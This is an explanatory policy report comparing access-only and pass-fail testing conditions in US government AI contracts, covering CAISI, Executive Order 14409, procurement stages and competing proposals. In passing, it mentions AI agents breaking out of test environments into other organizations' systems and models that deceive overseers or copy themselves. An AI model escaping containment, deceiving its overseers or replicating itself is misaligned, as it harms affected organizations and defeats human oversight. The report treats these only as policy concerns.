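# Access-only and pass-fail testing conditions in US government AI contracts

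## How the US government tests AI models and buys them

The US government tests the newest AI models for dangerous abilities and also buys AI from the companies that make them, so it could make its purchases depend on the test results. The dispute is over whether a contract should require only that a developer let the government test a model before release, or whether the developer should also lose the sale if the model does badly.

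An *access-only condition* is a contract term that requires a developer to let the government test a model before deployment. The developer can breach it by refusing the test, but not because of the results. Officials who dislike the results may warn the developer, ask for changes or buy from another developer, but no rule requires them to do any of these.

A *pass-fail gate* is a rule under which a test result decides whether the government can buy or use a model. It needs a *pass mark*, a stated result that the model must reach or must not exceed. For instance, a model might have to refuse a certain share of requests for help with a weapon, or stay below a certain score on a test of breaking into computer networks. A gate can impose an *award bar*, which stops the developer from winning the contract, or a *use bar*, which stops agencies from running the model, whatever contracts its developer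 holds. Suppose a developer sells two models and the newer one fails. The developer may lose the whole contract under an award bar, but under a use bar it can still sign the contract and earn money from the older model. A use bar also covers models that arrive without a new contract, such as when a supplier updates the model in a service that an agency already pays for. Neither bar stops the developer from selling the failed model to other customers.

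### The testing center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would be mainly responsible for the tests. It is a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. The department founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after President Joe Biden signed a broad executive order on AI. President Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the institute remained. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and shifted its focus toward national security and industrial competition.

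On September 29, 2026, Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The office then changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its agreements with developers date from before the change.

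Those agreements are the basis of its access to unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the two companies agreed to give NIST major new models both before and after public release. It adds that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out other developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5, 2026. By then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, and had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action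 Plan.

Developers often give testers versions of a model with its safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests) reduced or removed. Testers can then measure what the model can do without them, which matters if an attacker might later remove them. Evaluators from other agencies may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST lists three purposes, all of which the government can pursue with access alone: sharing information, prompting voluntary product improvements and giving the government a clear understanding of what AI can do.

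NIST's web page for the office, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, lists its duties as setting up voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", including cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. The center also assesses foreign models, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. None of the listed duties gives it power to approve or reject a model.

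The center is also a small, unstable organization to rely on for a decision about a large contract. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform.

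Who directs the center's staff is also changing. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked center officials to report informally to one of its offices. ABC News reports that critics fear political staff could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think closeness to the president might bring the center more money and standing. The critics' concern is a stronger objection to pass-fail conditions than to access-only ones, because under a pass-fail condition anyone who can slant a result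 can also decide who gets the contract.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is the main federal policy on testing AI models before release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, deals mostly with cyber defense. Section 3 covers new models and has three elements.

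It begins with a classified benchmarking process that tests how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. A model that crosses a threshold becomes a *covered frontier model*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence and codebreaking service, makes that designation after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and others. The order does not name CAISI, and it mentions CAISI's parent, NIST, only as the channel through which the Commerce Secretary gives advice. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) wrote that assessments under the order may build on CAISI's existing evaluations. That is plausible, but the order does not settle it. A contract that required "government testing" would therefore have to specify whose tests, since the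 NSA's concern classified cyber skills and CAISI's cover a wider range of dangers.

The order also sets out a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to *other trusted partners*, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. News accounts often describe this period as the 30 days before public release, but these partners may well receive the model before the public does. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the order set the limit at 90 days.

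The last element is a disclaimer that nothing in Section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. The disclaimer applies only to Section 3 and does not forbid agencies to use powers they have from other sources. The order does not mention federal contracts. Someone who favors a testing condition can argue that a buyer's terms are not a license, and an opponent can reply that the order gives such terms no support.

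Also in June, the administration used export controls, which are stronger than a voluntary framework and do not depend on a contract. According to Fortune (2026), the controls effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market, and the administration then worked with the company on the models' security before letting them return.

### The unpublished framework and the September accord

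The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. In early August the White House announced that they had met the deadline, but it did not release the text. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that the finished document was supposed to set the terms on which the government receives models, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, protection against leaks by insiders, and limits on the use of intellectual property. White House staff took companies through it at a meeting on August 4. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those present.

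Companies outside the process cannot read the framework. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios, for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, that only participating companies would get details, and it was unclear even which trusted partners would qualify. The order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework, so the White House chose to keep the framework secret. An official defended that choice to Axios, saying that unclassified material need not be broadcast to everyone. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Fortune reported. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News.

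An agency could save a lot of drafting by requiring suppliers to follow the framework, but a bidder who had never seen the document could not work out what compliance would cost. A pass mark based on the classified cyber threshold would be even harder to bid against, because the government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

A second voluntary arrangement followed on September 29, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and into other organizations' systems. Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page White House accord, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, is not among them.

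Each signatory promised to monitor its models' abilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment, and to keep them from hacking into systems. An internal team and an independent auditor are each to check that this monitoring works, and a board committee is to receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems they reveal. The accord raises the possibility that these steps might one day become law. For now it has no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), and Trump called it "morally binding". He also spoke of appointing about ten people to oversee the effort (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In November the administration had still not explained how it would monitor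 compliance, ABC News reported.

The accord and the CAISI agreements have different purposes. The accord concerns a company's own controls, which are checked by an outside auditor that the company partners with. None of its four steps requires a company to give a model to the government. An agency buying a model could ask for the auditor's report, but it would be relying on someone else's examination.

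### The stages of a federal purchase

Most agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a shared rulebook that sets out the steps from the first announcement to the end of the contract. The *contracting officer* is the official with authority to award, change and end a contract. A testing condition could be added at almost any step, and its effect depends a good deal on which step that is.

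**Solicitation.** The agency publishes what it wants, the contract terms and how it will choose. It would normally add an access-only condition at this stage, as a clause that binds the winner from signature. It could add a pass mark as a minimum requirement, which would rule out any offer built on a failing model, whatever the price. The model on offer is usually on sale already, so it is too late to test it before release. An access clause therefore mainly affects the developer's next models, while a pass mark can apply to the current one if someone has tested it.

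Before award, the contracting officer must make a **responsibility determination**, a finding that the bidder is fit to perform the contract. The officer usually does this late in the process, for the bidder in line to win, and looks at its finances, capacity, past performance and integrity. The solicitation can add special standards for a particular purchase. One might require the developer to have a testing agreement with CAISI and to have kept to it, which would be another form of access-only condition. A requirement that the model pass a test fits this step awkwardly, because the finding is about the company, and a sound company can build a model that fails.

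**Evaluation.** Agency staff compare the offers against the criteria in the solicitation. An agency can use a test result as a gate, which excludes offers that fall below a minimum, or as an *evaluation factor*, which raises or lowers a bidder's score without excluding anyone.

**Award.** The contracting officer signs a contract with the winner, and an award bar has to take effect by this point. Agencies commonly sign a broad contract and then place separate orders under it over several years. A rule could require a passing result before each order instead of before the broad contract is signed, which would let a developer compete for the contract while still repairing a model.

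**Performance.** Developers now replace their models so often that agency staff may end the year using one that did not exist when the contract began. An access clause is useful at this stage because it lets testers examine each new model before it reaches the agency. A use bar, which forbids using a model until it passes testing, also fits this stage. The agency can keep paying for a service while it blocks one model or stays on the previous version, if the supplier still offers it. The bar does not have to be in the contract. A senior official must authorize a federal information system before the agency operates it, and the agency could make a passing result a condition of that authorization. An agency cannot simply add a testing clause to a contract already in force, because the standard terms for commercial products require both sides to agree to a change in writing.

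**Renewal.** Many service contracts run for a year and give the government options to extend. Before using an option, the contracting officer must find that extending is in the government's interest, and can consider a worrying test result or a refusal of access. But an option extends the contract on its existing terms, so to add a testing clause the officer has to negotiate one or hold a new competition.

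The government can end a contract for cause, when the supplier has failed to perform, or for its own convenience, in which case it pays for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping. The financial difference between access-only and pass-fail conditions is largest at termination. Under an access-only condition, a developer that refuses the test has broken the contract and risks termination for cause. If the developer takes the test and does badly, it is still in compliance, so the government can end the contract only for convenience and must pay those costs. If the contract makes the pass mark a term of performance, a bad result is a failure to perform, and the government owes nothing for services it has not accepted.

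Agencies often get their models through a cloud provider or a reseller, which complicates all these stages because a reseller has no unreleased model to hand over. An access clause in such a contract has no practical effect unless it also requires the seller to get the same promise from the developer. A bar on use avoids this problem because it binds the agency's own staff.

### Whether any contract requires CAISI testing now

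Neither the executive order, CAISI's agreements, nor the September accord makes CAISI testing a condition of winning or keeping a federal contract. The order's framework is voluntary, and NIST also describes its agreements under the center's new name as voluntary. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still treated mandatory pre-release testing as a choice for Congress. It cited a House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment.

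National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump issued three days after the order, is the nearest thing to a standard for the government's own use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt "are designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A test might measure these qualities, but the CRS description mentions no required score and no role for CAISI in judging them. The memorandum also directs the agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, which would be harder if models had to meet a strict standard before agencies could use them.

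An agency may have written a testing clause into an individual contract, but this is hard to confirm because the full text of federal contracts seldom becomes public, especially when the work is classified.

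## The case for requiring access and nothing more

Most people who want the government to see AI models before release also want developers to be free to refuse. Much of the reasoning for making access a term of federal contracts therefore comes from people who have not endorsed such a term. They argue that early access lets the government learn of a dangerous ability before attackers have it, and that testing can start before anyone agrees on what score is safe. Developers may also share more when a bad result has no consequences for them, and the decision to release stays with the company that trained the model and knows it best.

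### Ball and Frazier's proposal

*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) set out the most detailed plan for voluntary testing. It was published on May 5, the day three more developers joined CAISI's testing program. Dean Ball had helped write the administration's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser, and Kevin Frazier directs an AI law program at the University of Texas. Anthropic had recently limited access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws, to selected organizations. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person 20 hours. Ball and Frazier worried that developers learn what such models can do weeks or months before the local governments, small businesses and others who must defend against them.

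Under their plan, a developer whose model had "materially new capabilities" would let CAISI test it two or three weeks before general release, but no one would tell the developer to hold the model back. CAISI would use objective, publicly disclosed evaluations. If it concluded that the model would expose critical infrastructure, governments or companies to attack, it would immediately tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. CISA's director would then decide whether a "specific significant incident" was likely to occur imminently. If so, the director could draw on the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to pay for vulnerability assessments, malware analysis and network protection for public and private organizations.

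The legal trigger is a weak point in this plan. Ball and Frazier think the mass release of such a model would probably count as a significant incident. But the incident must also be specific and imminent, and a model on general sale makes many attacks more likely without indicating a particular one. A cautious director might wait for an actual attack. Two or three weeks is also very little time for a small water utility to repair its network, though it could at least learn from a warning which systems to watch.

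Ball and Frazier expect developers to take part in federal testing out of self-interest. They imagine a model being released days before the November elections and then blamed for tampering with election systems, an accusation its developer would find hard to answer if it had skipped testing. They doubt that the president could compel testing, but they tell developers that volunteering is their best protection against a compulsory scheme.

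The draft executive order that leaked later that month was similar. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) defended it but conceded that developers that take part ship later than those that don't, and that officials who help choose the early recipients can favor some companies. They argued that these drawbacks were worth accepting because, without a settled process, officials would get access through back channels on terms that changed from case to case, and a serious attack would bring "indiscriminate and panicked" regulation.

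Ball soon decided that the signed order was not voluntary in practice. By June 26 the government had restricted both Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball called this de facto licensing and complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". That complaint supports the access-only side, since officials who cannot state a standard will struggle to enforce one. But according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, Ball wanted government-certified private auditors to check each developer against its own published safety plan. He did not propose going back to CAISI tests without consequences. Ball was about to join OpenAI at the time, though he said the views were his own.

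### Support from industry and policy groups

When Microsoft announced its agreement with CAISI in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, it wrote that testing for national security risks "necessarily must be a collaborative endeavor with governments", because governments have knowledge that companies lack. Microsoft and CAISI planned to develop test methods together. That would be awkward under a pass-fail gate, because the developer would be helping to design the test it had to pass. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, had already praised the emphasis on voluntary testing in June 2025, when the center became CAISI, saying it would promote innovation and protect national security, CIO Dive reported.

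The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues on more political grounds that the administration "does not need coercive authority to accomplish its goals" and that voluntary testing avoids "holding frontier models hostage for political concessions". Even if the safety tests were perfect, an official with the power to bar a model could use that power to demand changes to the model's answers about federal policy.

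Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, suggested that officials could advise developers before release instead of having a veto. In remarks on the website of Encode, an advocacy group, she said it "obviously would have been better for CISA to have early access to Mythos".

By late 2026 the largest developers disagreed about government oversight. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the published positions of five. Meta is the closest to access-only. It rejects pre-release review but offers the government partly trained models and help from its technical staff during training. Google wants developers to certify their own models to a new body that industry would fund and the government would supervise. OpenAI wants CAISI to become the central testing body but does not address whether it should be able to stop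 a release. Anthropic wants an agency that can block dangerous models, and Microsoft's 2023 policy paper called for licensing.

A company's preference for tests without consequences is weak evidence that such tests are enough, since the company profits from the release. Developers' willingness to give evaluators access is better evidence that access is workable. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, which is far more than a few weeks with a finished model.

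### From voluntary access to a contract term

Published proposals for contracts that require only access are hard to find. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants to use contracts, but its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) asks that developers be required to complete an evaluation and receive "a greenlight for release". A draft AI clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, would also go beyond access. MeriTalk reported that the government could suspend use of a system that did not meet the requirements until the supplier fixed it.

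Many supporters of voluntary testing would oppose an access-only condition because a developer that refused testing could lose its contract, which would not happen under a voluntary scheme. Some in the industry feared that even the voluntary order would turn into licensing, and *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes how purchasing could bring this about. An agency might begin by giving bidders credit for taking part in testing and later make it a minimum requirement. FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services, began as guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to agencies and was eventually written into statute. An access-only clause could be a step in a similar progression, and its wording could not stop a later administration from adding a pass mark.

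Contractors also worry about the burden. The Coalition for Government Procurement, an industry group, warned in its *Comments on Terms for AI* (2026) on GSA's draft that unnecessary requirements "can drive companies out of the Government marketplace". An access clause would require much less than that draft, but it would still be a problem for a small firm that builds on another company's model.

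Still, a requirement has advantages over voluntary agreements, which don't cover every developer. Meta, for example, was not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May. A developer can also withdraw from a voluntary agreement when a launch is urgent or a model is embarrassing, which is when the government would most want to examine it. A published clause would also give every supplier the same terms, unlike the White House's secret framework.

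### How an access-only clause would work

The clause would first require the developer to notify CAISI in writing some weeks before releasing a model. Defining which models count is difficult. Ball and Frazier's "materially new capabilities" leaves a lot to the developer's judgment, while the executive order's covered frontier models depend on a classified threshold, so a supplier would have to ask the government whether the clause applied. A simpler rule would cover every model the developer plans to sell to the agency, and every more capable model it plans to sell to anyone else.

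Testers need the version that customers will get and a copy with reduced safeguards, which CAISI's agreements already allow. The developer should also have to report later changes, because extra training or new tools could give the model abilities the testers never saw. Testing the partly trained models that Meta has offered would give an earlier warning, but a model might become much more capable before release.

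Proposals differ on how long access should last. Ball and Frazier suggest two or three weeks before general release, while the order allows up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, notes that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. The window has to close on a fixed date even if CAISI has not finished. Otherwise a short-staffed center could hold up a model just by being slow, even though the clause sets no standard for the model to pass. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month span in which developers released six models, so several windows could easily overlap.

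The clause must also say who receives the findings. CAISI and the developer would see all of them, and CISA would need anything relevant to network defense. It is harder to decide whether the contracting officer should see them. A bad report would probably lead the officer to buy less, which gives the developer a reason to be guarded. Without the report, though, the officer may buy a model that another part of the government considers dangerous. CAISI already works with buyers. Under a March 2026 agreement, described in NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), it helps GSA develop ways to evaluate models on USAi, a platform where agencies try out and adopt AI. For the secrecy terms, a drafter could start from the executive order, which calls for limits on how the government uses and discloses what it learns.

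A developer would breach the clause if it refused the test, gave notice late, cut off the testers early, released the model before the window closed, or supplied a weaker model than the one it sells. It would not be in breach if the model did badly, or if the developer disputed the findings, declined to make repairs and released the model on the planned date. CAISI would find it hard to prove that it had received a weaker model, so the clause should let it test the released version and compare the two. If the supplier is a reseller, the same duties must also bind the developer. The Energy Department's 2026 clause on "unbiased" AI is a precedent, as Tillipman notes that it binds subcontractors at every tier.

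### A worked example

A hypothetical developer sells $100 million of AI services a year to federal agencies and $20 billion to everyone else, so federal sales make up about 0.5% of its revenue.

The contract gives CAISI 30 days with each new model. On day 20, CAISI reports that a user with little training can get the model to attack the control systems of water utilities, and that the safeguards stop only some attempts. The developer replies that its monitoring will catch such users, and it releases the model on day 31.

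The developer has complied with the access clause, so the contracting officer cannot terminate for cause over the test result or refuse to pay for services that agencies have accepted. The clause gives nobody the power to delay the commercial launch. The government cannot add a pass mark to the contract unless the developer agrees. If the clause forbids disclosure, CAISI cannot warn the developer's other customers by publishing what it found.

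The government can still act on CAISI's findings. CAISI can share them with CISA if the clause allows that use, and CISA can then prepare the utilities and, if the legal test is met, pay for help. An agency can keep its staff on an older model, order less, decline to renew, or end the contract for convenience and pay the costs of stopping. But these steps are all optional, so one agency might block the model while another with the same report keeps using it. Even if every agency stopped buying, the developer would lose only about 0.5% of its revenue.

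The government has stronger tools outside the contract. It used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but that the evaluations apparently had little influence on what happened. So the hypothetical developer would avoid only the penalties in its contract, and officials could still stop the release, perhaps without giving much weight to the test results.

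### Whether developers would hide less

Testers who have the model can learn a lot from it, but they rely on the developer to tell them what only its staff know, such as failures during training, tricks that get around the safeguards, and methods that bring out the model's full ability. A developer that could lose a sale over a bad result has a reason to hand over the model and keep quiet about the rest. Without that risk, it may welcome the chance to find a flaw before an attacker does. Ball and Frazier worry more about leaks than penalties. They want CISA to protect model information as carefully as it protects reports from security researchers, "lest labs conclude that cooperation invites leakage rather than partnership".

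Aviation has the best-known scheme of this kind. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and it removes their names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents and crimes, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a fine or suspension. NASA has received more than two million reports, which suggests people will admit mistakes when it is safe, although nobody knows how many would have reported without the protection. The FAA brought in NASA because pilots were reluctant to confess to their regulator. That is a reason to keep what a developer volunteers to CAISI away from the officials who buy the developer's models.

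Aviation is an imperfect comparison, however. Thousands of pilots can report anonymously, while a handful of AI companies would be reporting on their own flagship products. Aviation also combines protected reporting with a strict pass-fail requirement, since an airline cannot fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it. Its record is therefore an argument against punishing disclosure and gives no reason to reject a pass mark.

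The evidence from AI is thin. European law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report one incident in May 2026 and has not said whether it reported another in June. LawAI thinks the unclear scope of the duty may be part of the reason, so the case does not show that fear of penalties kept the company quiet. It does suggest that an access clause should list the information that must come with the model. In the United States, developers have been fairly candid with CAISI and have even given it models without their safeguards, but there is no stricter American scheme for comparison.

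An access-only clause also cannot guarantee that a developer won't be harmed for being frank. Tillipman recounts that a contract dispute earlier in 2026 led the government to order all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that a court then temporarily blocked the order. After that order and the export controls, a developer could reasonably fear that officials would use its disclosures against it by other means. The government could promise in the contract not to do so, but would find that promise hard to keep if a disclosure were alarming enough.

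## The case for barring models that fail

In the worked example, the developer released a model that could help an amateur attack water utilities and still complied with its federal contracts, because the access clause required only that the model be tested. Supporters of a pass-fail condition argue that a buyer should not pay for a product it has found dangerous, and that a developer has little reason to prepare for a test it can fail without consequences.

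Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, criticized OpenAI on similar grounds in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law would have CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release but not "approve or block deployments", a clearer position than the one Pielemeier and colleagues attribute to the company. Khan called the result "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". A red team plays the attacker to find weaknesses. Under the blueprint, developers would at least have to publish the findings and would remain liable for severe harm. Khan thought this would work for most purposes but not for catastrophes, because a lawsuit does not undo an attack. An access-only clause could be weaker still, since it need not make the developer publish anything.

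Some conservatives also want the government to be able to reject AI models. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* quotes a letter in which Humans First supports mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous models, and compares them to nuclear materials and aircraft. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said in a May statement from the group that "voluntary commitments will not cut it". Humans First and Carson were both discussing approval before release, which goes well beyond federal purchasing.

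The argument against paying for a dangerous product is easy to accept when the danger is an ordinary defect. An agency should not buy a model that leaks the agency's files or ignores instructions, just as it should not buy a truck with faulty brakes. Skill at hacking is harder to treat as a defect, because a team that looks for flaws in government networks may want it, even though it makes the model dangerous in an attacker's hands. Refusing to buy the model also does not protect anyone from criminals who can buy it themselves. For dangerous skills, then, the case for a pass-fail condition depends mostly on whether withholding government money will push the developer to make the model safer for everyone.

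### The letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation

ARI wrote to Trump on May 11, 2026, after press reports that the White House planned to screen frontier models before release. It asked the administration to make federal contracts conditional on a developer completing a pre-deployment evaluation and getting the "greenlight". NIST and CAISI would write the evaluation methods, benchmarks and disclosure formats.

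The White House was reportedly most concerned about cyberattacks. ARI wanted the screening to also cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It suggested that the government consider other dangers as well, such as models that deceive their overseers or copy themselves.

The screening would apply to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing to train frontier models in the previous 12 months, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. ARI preferred these limits to a technical threshold, which could soon be out of date because a model's abilities also depend on the software around it and the computing power it uses. The government would count affiliated companies together to stop a developer from splitting itself up to stay below the limits. Developers below both limits would be exempt, even if they built a dangerous model.

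The Reuters story *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (Godoy, 2026) reported that ARI wanted CAISI to "take the lead" on mandatory requirements. The letter is more cautious, giving CAISI "at a minimum, a technical-advisory role" until Congress can create a dedicated agency. It does not specify who would give approval or what result would earn it. An agency would have to settle both before putting the proposal into a solicitation.

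ARI treated contracts as a tool the administration could use immediately. For the longer term, it asked for an enforcement office in the Commerce Department that could fine developers for administrative violations and refer false statements to the Federal Trade Commission and willful crimes to the Justice Department. It also wanted developers to report on cyber and weapons risks under the Defense Production Act. The letter called gates before release "necessary but insufficient", because unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos while Anthropic was still restricting it.

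The letter also addressed the risk that officials would abuse their power to bar models. Reviewers would have to step aside if their agency was in a lawsuit, contract dispute or enforcement action against the developer. This rule would have mattered in 2026, when the government was in a contract dispute with Anthropic while also deciding whether the company's models could stay on the market.

By August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was asking for much more than a contract condition. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes binding federal standards, government examiners, and emergency orders that could halt a release or recall a model. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. ARI wanted the government to block models only under written rules, and complained that the administration was already "regularly preventing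 frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

### Approval regulation

The green light in ARI's letter is a form of approval regulation, under which a company cannot legally sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until tests have satisfied a regulator that it is safe. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) introduces the idea with a drug disaster. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid version of a common strep throat medicine after its laboratory had checked the flavor, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested it for toxicity. It contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

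Salvador's plan for AI follows the FAA's process for certifying aircraft. A developer planning a very large training run would first apply for permission and predict how capable the model would be at each stage. During training, the regulator would compare the model with those predictions and list requirements for it. The developer would then design an experiment to show that the model met each requirement, and could release the model only after the regulator verified the results. The regulator could also recall the model later, much as the FAA grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX in 2024.

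Salvador argues that such a gate would give developers a reason to build safer products and gather evidence about them, because they would need approval. Even a weak gate, with officials taking the company's records on trust, might encourage more testing. But a developer could do more testing and still hide its model's flaws, since it needs only the results that help its case. ARI's August plan addresses a similar problem in its reporting rules for automated AI research, which would punish false statements but never "a truthful disclosure alone". A pass-fail gate could not fully offer the same protection, because a truthful disclosure might cause the model to fail.

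*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes introducing a release gate more gradually, as the last of four phases. The first three cover pre-training risk assessments, tighter security, and data center audits. In the fourth, developers would start by sharing their own safety results. Independent testers would then examine the models, and eventually regulators would use those tests to decide whether to authorize release. If the tests did not show that a model was acceptably safe, regulators could require more tests, stronger safeguards, or further training, so an inconclusive result would count against the developer. Belfield would enforce the rules by controlling access to advanced chips, which developers need far more than they need federal customers.

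Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought in 2023 and 2024 that binding rules would be premature. In June 2026, after Mythos, he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that regulators should treat frontier models like airplanes and block or reverse their release if they fall short. He would limit that power to the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these rules because smaller rivals might struggle to afford compliance, but the rules would also apply to its most profitable models.

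A purchasing bar is a much smaller step than any of these plans. A release bar makes it illegal to sell a failed model to anyone, while a purchasing bar only keeps the model away from agencies and their data. It helps the public only if the developer improves the model to win the sale. But a mistaken failure does less harm under a purchasing bar, because the developer can keep selling to everyone else. The government can also act sooner, because procurement, as Khan notes, "needs no new authority to use", although particular terms may still face legal challenges. ARI's letter combines the two kinds of bar, since officials would have to decide whether a model was fit for public release before deciding whether its developer was eligible for a contract.

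### The precedent in cybersecurity

Before ARI wrote its letter, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), which used the government's experience with cybersecurity to argue for enforcing AI standards through federal purchasing. Federal agencies award more than $760 billion in contracts a year, and companies that change their practices to win them often extend the changes to their commercial business. This is partly why NIST's cybersecurity framework became a de facto standard around the world. If AI developers responded the same way, purchasing requirements could protect people who never deal with an agency.

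The Defense Department also learned that it could not simply trust suppliers to certify their own security, as it had at first. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they lacked many required protections, including some of the most basic. The department then proposed inspecting suppliers before awarding contracts, but suppliers and agencies objected to the bureaucracy and to outside auditors. A revised plan cut the number of suppliers needing an audit from 221,286 to 78,085. Schoemaker cites estimated yearly costs of about $14,300 for a company that assesses itself and $37,000 for one that needs outside certification. The department began adding the revised requirement to contracts in November 2025, so suppliers in a field other than AI can already be barred from an award based on an assessment.

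Schoemaker recommended strict checks only for the riskiest AI systems. Private auditors could do much of the auditing, but the government would make the final decision. With so few frontier developers, the number of audits should be manageable.

The comparison is weaker for the test itself. A security auditor can check whether a supplier has installed a known protection, but an AI tester has to judge how a model will behave in situations nobody has tried. Developers may also be less willing to extend AI safeguards to their commercial products. A company loses little by protecting all its passwords properly, but a stricter filter may refuse legitimate requests and annoy paying customers.

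### What a gate must specify

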